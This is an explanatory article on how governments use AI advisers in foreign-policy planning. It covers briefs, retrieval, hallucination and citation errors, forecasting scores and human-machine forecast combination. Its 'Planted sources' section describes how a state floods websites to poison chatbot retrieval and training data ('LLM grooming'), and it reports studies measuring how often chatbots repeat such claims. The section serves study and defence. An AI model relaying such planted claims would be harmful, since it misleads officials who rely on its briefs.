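# AI as an Adviser in Foreign-Policy Planning and in the Review of Past Decisions

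## What advisory systems are and where governments use them

Foreign ministries, defence departments and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise reports, estimate what other states will do, draft policy options and review past decisions. In most of this work, a person still makes the decision. A *decision aid* is a system that supplies information, estimates or recommendations to that person. *Advisory use* is use in which the system's output has no effect unless an authorised person acts on it. Whether a program's use is advisory depends on the procedures of the office using it, so it can differ between offices that use the same program.

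### Four roles

A system informs when it supplies facts or documents, such as a summary of the night's embassy reports. It estimates when it gives a likelihood or a quantity for something nobody yet knows, such as the chance of a coup within six months. It recommends when it ranks the available options or proposes one. It decides when its output takes effect without anyone's approval, and this is the only one of the four uses that is not advisory.

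The lines between summarizing, recommending and deciding can blur. A summary that leaves out the one dissenting cable can shape a choice as much as a recommendation would, and a recommendation that an overworked official approves unread is effectively a decision. US State Department staff, for example, have an in-house chatbot, StateChat, for writing and research. In June 2025, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025), the department announced that it would also use StateChat to help pick the foreign service officers who sit on its promotion panels. StateChat is recommending if an official reviews each name and can remove it, but it is deciding if the list goes through without review.

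### A troop build-up, from first report to review

An invented case shows the tasks in the order they arise. On a Monday, a foreign ministry learns that a larger neighbour is moving troops towards their shared border. The evidence is an embassy cable, commercial satellite images and videos of trains carrying tanks. The neighbour says the troops are on an exercise.

The desk officer asks a *language model*, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft documents, to summarize everything that has come in. The summary gives the number of a brigade that none of the reports mention. This is a *hallucination*, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The officer needs *provenance*, the record of which source each statement came from and how old that source is, to catch the error. She can also see from this record that two of the "new"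 videos date from the previous autumn.

The minister wants to know how likely an attack is, and the ministry's forecasters put the chance of a border crossing within 30 days at 30%. A single outcome cannot prove such a number right or wrong, so the forecasters keep score over many forecasts. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the events that they put at 30%, about three in ten should occur. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between a forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over *N* forecasts:

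Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. A forecast of a 30% chance of an attack scores 0.09 if no attack comes and 0.49 if one does. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Staff then draft *courses of action*, planned options that each state who would do what, with what means and in what order. The ministry's three options are to protest privately, issue a joint public warning with allies, or send two of its own brigades to the border. Several officers fear that sending the brigades would lead to *escalation*, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. So they try the options in a *wargame*, a structured simulation in which players make decisions for the sides in a conflict. A language model plays the neighbour's general staff.

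By Thursday the minister has a summary, a probability, three options and a computer-made ranking with the brigades at the top. The minister could misuse this advice in two ways. *Automation bias* is following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. The minister chooses the joint warning and writes down why, and the troops go home five weeks later.

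Eight months later, the ministry holds an *after-action review*, a structured review of what people intended, what happened, why, and what to change. Everyone in the room now knows that no attack came, and this distorts their judgement. *Hindsight bias* is judging a known outcome to have been more predictable than it was; several officials now remember the build-up as plainly an exercise. *Outcome bias* is judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out. The warning looks wise because nothing bad followed, although the minister could not have known that on the Thursday. A language model used in the review can show a related fault called *temporal leakage*, the use of knowledge from after the date at which it is supposed to be judging. Its training text may include news of the withdrawal, which can affect its answer about what the evidence supported at the time.

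### Three kinds of aid

A language-model assistant takes in a question, often with documents attached, and produces text one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. Many assistants also use software that searches an approved collection for passages matching the question and supplies them to the model with it. This makes the model less likely to invent information, though it can still misstate the passages. Such assistants are appealing because they accept almost any task in plain language, but their prose is just as smooth when the content is wrong.

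Statistical forecasting models work from a table. Each row might describe one country in one month. The columns hold measurements such as income, type of government and recent violence, and a last column records whether the event of interest followed. Fitting the model means finding the weights on the measurements that best reproduce the past outcomes. The model then applies those weights to the current month's measurements to produce a probability. In the invented case, the ministry could use a model of this kind to find out how often comparable build-ups had led to fighting. The model would not use the tank videos unless someone had coded them as a column.

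A data-fusion system combines many data feeds. It matches records that refer to the same thing (such as a train that appears in both a video and a satellite image), places them on a common map, and scores them by rules or learned weights. The user gets a picture of the situation and, in some systems, a ranked list of options or targets. The weights that produce a ranking are much harder to inspect than the ranking itself. One example of a data-fusion system is the US military's Maven Smart System, which processes imagery and full-motion video, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*.

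### Earlier computer aids

Governments were interested in such tools long before language models. In the mid-1960s Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came to believe that a nuclear confrontation would begin with a minor conflict that got out of control. He and a colleague, Amelia Leiss, designed CASCON, a computer system for looking up and comparing local wars. *CASCON Project* (Bloomfield and Beattie, 1992) describes it as an experimental retrieval system to help policy analysts deal with developing conflicts.

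By January 1986, CASCON held more than 60 small wars fought since 1945, with about 500 pieces of background information on each, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A computer system to aid peacekeepers*. It was intended for students and State Department officials, who described a new conflict, real or imagined, by its causes and conditions. The program then displayed the past wars that resembled it. MIT's *Instructor's Guide to Teaching with CASCON*, from 1999, describes a "Compare" function that searched 85 histories coded by experts for the cases that shared the most significant factors with the new one in a given phase of the conflict. The user, rather than the program, then judged how likely the conflict was to escalate. The guide presents CASCON as a classroom exercise for undergraduates, and neither the guide nor the newspaper names a policy decision that it altered.

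Others tried to have the computer do the estimating. From the 1990s the CIA funded a group of academics, later known as the Political Instability Task Force, who fitted statistical models to past civil wars and collapses of government to identify the countries most at risk. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita built bargaining models. Experts supply numbers for each player's position on an issue, its influence and how much it cares, and the program calculates the outcome that pressure and trading should produce. Bueno de Mesquita claimed high accuracy for these forecasts, but some of the credit for a good forecast belongs to the experts whose judgements the program uses.

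The broadest claim came from a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Artificial intelligence and foreign policy decision-making* (Berkoff, 1997). Berkoff asked how AI would have changed decisions in the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Yom Kippur War, and concluded that it would both strengthen decision-making and remove obstacles to it. The finding rests on Berkoff's judgement of what an imagined system would have done, made with knowledge of how both crises had ended.

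### Present use

The State Department's StateChat began with 150 testers. A trial version reached 8,000 people over five months, and the department counted more than 62,000 users by June 2026, according to Smith's *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, the page for a vendor-sponsored webcast, reports that the department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI over two years. The demand is easy to understand, since department personnel produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. The fund, which is part of the US government, put $18.2 million into the project. StateChat is for sensitive but not classified information, as Nextgov/FCW's *State department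 releases playbook for generative AI* (2026) explains, so it would not cover the classified intelligence that a ministry watching a troop build-up would want in its summary.

The evidence of benefit covers time saved, but not whether cables or decisions improved. Users report saving an average of two hours a week, and the TMF puts the total across the main uses at 20,000 hours a week. Two hours for each of 62,000 people would come to 124,000, so either most of the people counted as users save much less than the average, or the total leaves a great deal out. The department's own survey, which Smith describes, ran for a month from late August 2025 and drew 2,706 usable responses. Ninety percent of regular users said that they saved time, with an average of 1.6 hours per week per task. Participation was voluntary, however, and the department warned against drawing statistical inferences from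 the results. Regular users who had saved no time blamed the quality of the answers, the time they spent verifying them and poor links with the systems they already used.

The Pentagon's numbers are larger. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models for service members, civilian staff and contractors. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports a senior official's statement at a conference that, by September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and about half a million were using generative AI nearly every day. The official also said that roughly 80,000 people were using generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration, and that the department would extend the models to its secret and top-secret networks. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*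 (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure that is hard to reconcile with a total of 1.7 million users. The officials may have been counting different groups, but either way the totals indicate little more than an order of magnitude.

Outside the United States, the British government and NATO have both made deals with Palantir, the American data company behind Maven. According to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*, NATO's communications agency completed its purchase of a version of Maven for the alliance's operational command in March 2025. That September, Britain announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for military decision-making and targeting, with opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years. Both arrangements serve armed forces, and neither shows how a foreign ministry would use such a system.

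Wide access has not necessarily changed how the work runs. *Automating the Action Officer*, by the Pentagon strategic planner Canter (2026), reports that action officers, the staff who handle the Pentagon's daily business, still do essentially what their predecessors did in 1996 or 1956. They make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate between offices. Canter breaks a typical job into five stages (requirement, assignment, analysis, deliverable and implementation) and follows one failed task through all of them. The task was to merge operational and intelligence reporting into a new decision-support tool. It reached Canter weeks overdue, after several offices had received it by mistake. The memo named no point of contact, and a deputy had signed it just before leaving.

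Canter thinks software with access to organisation charts and regulations would have sent the memo to the right desk, and that routing is the task where automation would most reliably beat a person. Canter considers analysis the riskiest stage to hand over, and would have officers frame the problem themselves before they open the tool, then use it mainly to look for weaknesses in the plan. More automation would not have saved this project, and might have made a bad idea look more credible. This is one insider's opinion, not backed by measurements, but it is compatible with the usage figures, since half a million people can use a chatbot every day and still write the same papers for the same chain of offices.

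### The case for wider use and the case for caution

The most concrete proposal for going further concerns the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates US foreign policy. Two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council* during the transition from Biden to Trump. The paper criticises the council for still relying on Word documents and PowerPoint attachments. It proposes that the outgoing and incoming teams save decision memos and the summaries of conclusions from interagency meetings, and that a contractor adapt a language model to them. Staff would use the model, alongside new intelligence estimates, to summarise past debates, draft questions for each department and generate options. They could also test the national strategy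 against invented scenarios to see where it fails. On Ukraine, for example, a new team could quickly review its predecessor's worries about escalation and look for other approaches. Experts would still do the analysis, but they would work faster and with a longer institutional memory.

*AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes a secure AI system across the State Department, with negotiation modelling and predictive dashboards. It would also make promotion depend on AI literacy and the successful use of AI tools. Training officers in AI is sensible, but the promotion rule is more doubtful because it would give them a reason to use the tools on problems where they shouldn't.

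The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University urges caution about these systems. Its advice is for military commanders, but most of it also applies to diplomats. People's actions are harder to predict than physical processes because no accurate models of human interaction exist and much of the relevant behaviour is hard to observe. Data about war is scarce, and some of it comes from deliberate deception. Systems tend to fail in settings unlike their training data. Language models can present wrong information confidently, and users under stress may be more inclined to accept it. CSET accepts that commanders may use these systems, but wants them to decide in advance when and where their units may do so, train and qualify the operators, recertify units regularly and keep a record of errors.

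In practice, both camps keep a person in charge, but they disagree about how far the past can guide the next decision. CSIS expects the models to yield "data-driven policy recommendations, not assumptions". But if only a few past crises resemble the current one, as CSET's point about scarce data implies, the recommendations still depend on assumptions about which cases count as similar.

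## Gathering and summarising information

Before a foreign ministry can compare a crisis with past ones, its staff have to establish what is happening now. In the hypothetical troop build-up, that means condensing cables, images and press reports into a few pages that the minister can read before a meeting. A language model can draft those pages in seconds, but staff base the forecast and the options on them, so any mistake carries over into both.

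### A procedure for briefs

A careful office would work in six steps:

1. Frame the question. "What is happening at the border?" is too broad to search for. "Which units have arrived within 50 km of the border since 1 March, and what is the evidence for each?" is much easier to match against documents, and a reader can see where the answer has gaps. The wording should be neutral, since models tend to echo the view of the person asking.
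2. Retrieve the documents. The officer chooses which collections to search and keeps a list of what the search returned.
3. Summarise them. The model drafts short claims that a person could check one by one.
4. Attach sources. Each claim links to the passage behind it, since a link to a 40-page report is little help.
5. Mark disagreement and age. If the embassy counts four battalions and the satellite analysts count two, the brief gives both numbers. It also gives the date of each observation, because an entry that was right when someone filed it can go stale, as a target record at Minab in Iran did.
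6. Check by sampling. Before the brief goes to the minister, an officer opens the sources for some of the claims.

The model saves time on the second and third steps, but the last three use up some of that time, as some StateChat users have found.

### How a model searches before it answers

Engineers call the usual method retrieval-augmented generation. Software first cuts every document in the store into passages, often a few hundred words long. A small model then turns each passage into a long list of numbers, an *embedding*, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the officer asks a question, the same model turns the question into a list too. The software compares the question's list **q** with each passage's list **d**, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

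similarity = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| × |**d**|)

The similarity score is near 1 when a passage and the question are close in meaning and near 0 when they are unrelated. The software adds the highest-scoring passages, perhaps ten, to the question. The language model receives the combined text and uses it to write an answer, citing the passages if instructed to.

Errors can enter at every stage. The store may lack the right document or hold only an old version. It also over-represents whatever is easy to collect. Satellites, for example, can photograph tanks on railway wagons but not the orders that sent them there. CSET lists sensor availability among the factors that skew military data.

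Splitting documents into passages can also separate a report from the warning attached to it. One passage may report that a brigade has reached the border, while the next warns that the report comes from a single source who has been wrong before. If the search returns only the first passage, the language model does not receive the warning.

The similarity score measures whether a passage is about the same subject as the question, not whether it is true or recent. A report from last autumn about the same railway line can therefore outrank one from this morning, and ten near-identical press stories can take all ten places and push out the one cable that contradicts them. The language model can then add its own mistakes, such as merging two passages about different brigades, filling a gap with something from its training, or citing a passage that does not support the claim.

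### Guessing when the answer is missing

Sometimes nobody has reported what the minister wants to know. A good assistant would then reply that the documents do not contain the answer, but current models differ enormously in how often they say that they lack one.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The questions cover law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct:

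hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version of Artificial Analysis' test introduced in October 2026, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

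These rates leave out the questions that a model got right, so they do not give the share of all answers that are false. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which allows a fairer comparison when read alongside the rates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the October list, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a rate of 11%, which implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and just under 5% incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than four times as many incorrect ones.

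For a brief, the model that more readily leaves a blank when unsure is usually the better choice, because an officer can see a blank and send someone to fill it but can't tell a false brigade number from a true one by looking at it. Access may be an obstacle, though. Artificial Analysis noted in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) that Google was still limiting Carbon to selected users at the end of October.

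The test measures what models recall from training, so its rates do not predict how often a model given the right cable will misreport it. They are more relevant when a search finds nothing. A ministry could test that case by asking questions whose answers it knows are not in the store and counting how often the model replies that the answer is missing.

### Faulty answers and false citations

Questions about the news are closer to a ministry's daily work, since the assistant has to find recent sources and report them correctly. The largest test is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

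That figure includes answers the graders marked down for missing context or for mixing fact with opinion, as well as those with factual errors. According to the German broadcaster DW, which took part, 20% of answers had major factual errors. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while every other assistant was below 25%. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, Gemini accounts for more than half of the sourcing failures.

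The graders worked for organisations whose journalism these assistants reuse, so they had a stake in the result. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested, so the percentages are probably out of date. The kinds of fault change more slowly. The toolkit that EBU and BBC published with the study lists invented sources and links, claims about sourcing that nobody can verify, and misattributed syndicated material. The last matters most to an intelligence analyst. If three newspapers print the same agency story and the assistant credits each newspaper, one source looks like three independent ones.

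### Lost qualifications

A summary of sound documents can still mislead, because it can drop the words that limited a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee measured this in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* by comparing 4,900 summaries from ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full-length articles from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three changes: from a statement about particular people or quantities to one about a whole category, from past tense to present tense, and from a finding to a recommendation.

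One example is a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. At two specific weekly doses, the drug controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 left out the doses and the 26-week period, and claimed that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in such patients.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When ChatGPT-4o summarised the same abstracts, 65 of its summaries contained one. Telling it not to introduce inaccuracies raised the number to 80. The same instruction raised DeepSeek's number from 46 to 87 but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 31 to 24. Across the models, the instruction roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that naming the error may have made it more likely, but they did not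 test this.

Medical experts had also summarised the full articles for other doctors, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles themselves. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. A model's *temperature* setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Setting it to zero instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

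The method counts even a harmless change from "was" to "is" as an error, and the researchers did not judge whether the broader claims were true. They ran their last tests in March 2025, on models that developers have since replaced. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on telling a model to be accurate.

Intelligence reports are full of the qualifications that these models dropped. "One source reported on Tuesday that two companies had drawn live ammunition" could become "Troops at the border are drawing live ammunition." A minister deciding whether to send two brigades might act on the second sentence but wait on the first. Readers may also disagree about what the second sentence means. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified statements differently. The safest remedy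 is to copy the source's date and statement of confidence word for word next to each claim, so that the model cannot rewrite them.

### Planted sources

A hostile state can exploit retrieval software, which looks for text that resembles the question. The state writes a false story to resemble the questions it expects and publishes it on many websites with different names. Once search engines have indexed the copies, a search on the subject returns several of them, and the model receives what looks like agreement among independent sources. The copies may also end up in the training data for later models. Researchers call this tactic *LLM grooming* (LLM stands for large language model).

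The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) reports that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. They published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a report for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Few people seem to read the sites. The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, so human readers may not be the main audience.

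NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Sadeghi and Blachez report that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time.

A later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids*, reported a much lower figure. In April 2025, researchers gave 13 prompts to four chatbots, running each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

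The researchers also object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. They attribute the citations to *data voids*, topics on which good sources have published little, so that a search finds mostly bad ones. Almost all 34 citations came in response to narrow prompts about details that the mainstream press had not covered, such as specific claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, the citations should have appeared across all kinds of prompt.

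The later study is more transparent, and its figure is the better guide to what an ordinary user would see. That figure is less reassuring for a foreign ministry, because officials often ask narrow questions about places that the international press ignores, which is where the Pravda links turned up. The links also came almost entirely from Copilot, which cited the network in nearly a third of its 104 answers. Data voids do not rule out manipulation either. According to the study, someone may create a void artificially, and a state that floods an empty topic with its own stories is exploiting a void whether or not it created it. The study used only 13 prompts, too few to establish how often this happens.

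Restricting the search to an approved collection keeps out fringe outlets, but their stories can still enter indirectly. Lawfare describes how a story can saturate fringe outlets and then spread to the wider web, where AI systems pick it up. An embassy's press summary could also repeat the story, which would then enter the ministry's own records under an official cable number. The provenance record therefore has to trace each claim back to whoever first made it, and the brief should count those original sources instead of the documents that repeat them.

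### Checking the brief

Almost no public controlled studies have examined how intelligence analysts or diplomats gather and summarise information with language models. The evidence on errors comes from quiz questions, news and medical papers, and it does not show how many mistakes a trained desk officer would catch, or whether the officer would have made fewer without the model. Until such studies exist, a ministry has to rely on its own checks.

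To check a claim in the brief, the officer opens the linked passage and compares the wording of the two, including any qualifications. The officer then finds out who made the observation and when, and whether the other sources cited for the claim rely on the same person.

Checking everything this way takes time, and a low error rate makes it tempting to skip. Suppose that a brief contains 100 claims and each is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is

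0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. On average, two claims will be wrong. For a 90% chance of a flawless brief, each claim would have to be right with a probability of about 0.999. Real errors tend to cluster, since a model that misreads one cable may get every claim from that cable wrong. At the same average error rate, clustering makes a flawless brief more likely, but a flawed one will tend to have several mistakes on the same subject.

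Now suppose that the officer checks 20 of the 100 claims at random and finds nothing wrong. How much this proves depends on how many errors there are to find:

| Wrong claims among the 100 | Chance that a random sample of 20 contains none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 13 | 4% |

A sample with no errors is good evidence that the brief does not contain many, since the sample would rarely miss them all if 13 or more claims were wrong. It is little evidence that the brief does not contain one or two. If two of the 100 claims were wrong, the officer would have to check 78 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling therefore tests the system and the brief's general quality, but the officer still needs to check the handful of claims on which the decision depends every time, such as whether the troops have live ammunition. If the sample turns up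 an error, the officer should check every other claim from the same document.

Checking a sample of the brief's claims cannot reveal what the brief left out, because a document that the search missed, such as a dissenting cable, produces no claim to check. To find omissions, the officer has to draw a few documents at random from the store, including some that the search did not return, and look for their contents in the brief.

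## Estimating what is likely to happen

A checked brief can establish that two brigades have reached the border, but the minister also needs to know what they are likely to do next. Nobody can be certain, so the useful answer is a probability, stated in a way that lets the ministry check later how accurate its estimates are.

### From a worry to a forecast

A forecasting question needs a deadline and a test that anyone could apply. "Will the neighbour attack?" has no deadline, and officials could argue afterwards about whether shelling a customs post counted as an attack. A better question would be "Between 10 March and 8 April, will at least 100 of the neighbour's soldiers cross the border without our government's permission, according to the joint border commission?" Even specialists find such questions hard to write. The forecasting website Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in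 its early 2026 tournament for AI systems, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*.

A question this narrow leaves out a blockade or a missile strike, so staff usually need several questions. They should also ask what the minister would do differently at 10% and at 60%, because a forecast that would change nothing is not worth the effort. *Bloomberg Terminals for the Rest of Us*, by someone whose job is to think about the future for decision-makers, argues that greater accuracy alone will not make forecasts useful to them.

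The estimate starts from the *base rate*, how often the event happened in comparable cases. If three of ten similar build-ups ended in a crossing, the starting point is 30%. Without a list of comparable cases, a forecaster can at least lean towards the status quo, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the Metaculus tournament resolved as No. Metaculus builds this into the prompt for its own forecasting programs. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to Yes, and one that leads to No. The program runs the prompt five times and combines the results.

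Officers and the model should make their estimates separately. Each officer writes down a number before seeing anyone else's, and the model's prompt leaves out the officers' numbers. Staff then combine the estimates and record the result with its date, evidence and reasons.

New evidence should change the forecast according to how much more likely that evidence is under one outcome than the other. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. If field hospitals arrive, and the officers judge this to be twice as likely before an attack as before an exercise, the odds double to 6 to 7, or about 46%. The forecast should also fall as days pass without a crossing. If the original 30% assumed a constant daily risk over 30 days and nothing has happened by day 15, the chance of a crossing in the remaining time is 1 − √0.7, or about 16%. Leaving the forecast at 30% would imply that the daily risk had risen.

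### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose that an officer believes the chance of an event is *q* but reports *p*. If the belief is right, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is zero only when the officer reports the probability they actually believe. An officer who believes the probability is 60% but writes 30% to avoid alarming the minister adds 0.09 to the expected score. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and the officer cannot reduce it.

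Checking calibration takes a lot of forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of 50 events a 30% chance, about 15 should happen, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 9 to 21. Even if the forecaster's "30%" events actually happen 40% of the time, the count would fall within that range more often than not.

Good calibration is also compatible with knowing very little. If coups occur in 2% of cases, someone who says 2% every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot pick out the country in danger. The Brier score for this is 0.0196, which looks superb next to the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. Forecasters therefore use a *skill score*, which compares a forecast with a simple reference such as the base rate:

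skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast / Brier score of the reference)

A skill score of zero means that the forecast adds nothing to the reference.

### Combining a human and a machine estimate

Suppose an officer estimates a 0.6 probability that the neighbour will extend its exercise past the announced end, and a model outputs 0.9. The average of the two is 0.75.

| Forecast | Score if the exercise is extended | Score if it is not |
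|---|---|---|
| Officer, 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Model, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Average, 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| Mean of the two separate scores | 0.085 | 0.585 |

The average scores 0.0225 better than the mean of the two scores in both cases. This holds for any two forecasts *a* and *b* and either outcome *o* (1 or 0), because

[(*a* − *o*)² + (*b* − *o*)²] / 2 − [(*a* + *b*)/2 − *o*]² = [(*a* − *b*)/2]²

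and a square is never negative. The more the two disagree, the more the ministry gains by averaging instead of picking one of them at random.

Averaging the two forecasts may still give a worse result than picking the better one. The model alone would have had a Brier score of 0.01 if the exercise went on, and the officer alone 0.36 if it did not. Over many questions, the plain average is more accurate than the better forecaster only if the gap between their Brier scores is less than half the mean squared difference between their forecasts. If an officer's and a model's forecasts are typically 0.3 apart, averaging in the officer's forecast makes the result worse only when the model's Brier score is more than 0.045 better.

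A much weaker forecaster can still improve a combined forecast if its weight is small enough. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compares ways of combining forecasts on 4,974 questions. An external forecast, adjusted for calibration, had a Brier score of 0.0757, while the best single language model had a worse score of 0.0946. Adding language models to the external forecast lowered the score to 0.0732, a 3.35% improvement over the external forecast alone. More flexible ways of combining them were not significantly better.

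Before language models were in wide use, the US intelligence services' research agency, IARPA, tried combining people and machines in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that one system, SAGE, which merged human forecasts with machine forecasts such as extrapolations of a data series, beat its human-only baseline. The paper also describes a method in which people chose their own comparison cases and looked up the base rates in historical databases. Those people beat the statistical models, which suggests that choosing the cases is a good use of an officer's time.

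### People forecasting with an assistant

Officers may prefer to talk a question through with a model and then give a single number. Schoenegger and colleagues tested this in November 2023 with 991 people recruited online. Each person forecast six end-of-year figures, including the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean and the dollar's value in roubles. One group could consult a GPT-4 Turbo model instructed to follow the habits of the best human forecasters. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model told to give no forecasts.

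The good assistant cut the average error by 24% compared with the control group, and the deliberately poor one cut it by 28%. The difference was not significant. Yet the poor assistant's own forecasts were less accurate than the good one's on all six questions. It overestimated the Mediterranean arrivals by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one.

Much of this odd result comes from a question about Bitcoin's "hash rate", a measure of the network's computing power whose values are enormous. Many people guessed far too low, possibly because they confused it with Bitcoin's price, and the poor assistant's inflated figures happened to bring guesses closer to the right answer. Without that question, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%. The researchers dropped the question only after seeing the data, so these results are weaker evidence than the original comparison. On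 the rouble question, the group with the poor assistant did worse than the control group.

The researchers also took the median forecast of each group, as an office might do with its staff. Again leaving out Bitcoin, the median's error was 0.11 with the good assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the poor assistant. The poor assistant had improved individual forecasts on average but made the group's median less accurate, probably because it replaced wild guesses that were too high or too low with smaller errors in the same direction, which do not cancel out. With Bitcoin included, the poor assistant's group had the best median, so the evidence is inconclusive. Even so, an office whose forecasters all consult the same assistant should not treat their forecasts as independent.

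The experiment had no group working without an assistant. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) included such a group in a small pilot using live questions from the betting site Polymarket. People alone had a Brier score of 0.147, and the models alone scored 0.055. Among people with access to a model, scores varied with how they used it. The 24 who mostly adopted its answer scored 0.104. Nine who used it to check a guess they had already made scored 0.317, worse than always answering 50%. Another nine, who argued back and forth with the model, scored 0.038, close to the market's 0.035.

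Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards, and the nine successful ones also scored higher for curiosity and intellectual humility, so their success may be due more to these traits than to the method. The pilot is still relevant to the advice to write down a number first, because an officer who then asks the model whether the number looks reasonable is doing roughly what the worst group did. Combining the officer's and the model's estimates by a rule fixed in advance avoids this, because the officer cannot decide how much weight to give the model's disagreement.

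### AI forecasters against experts

By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as human experts on short-term questions with public answers. As recently as October 2025, *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, beat every model on the benchmark ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025).

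According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench has two types of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from databases, including ACLED, a record of political violence, while "market" questions come from prediction sites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. It splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material and filters it, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning.

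The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The human data are also limited. *The Copier Line* points out that the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much toward their overall score as their 521 dataset questions. The institute acknowledges that extrapolating from the 2024 results becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for fall 2026.

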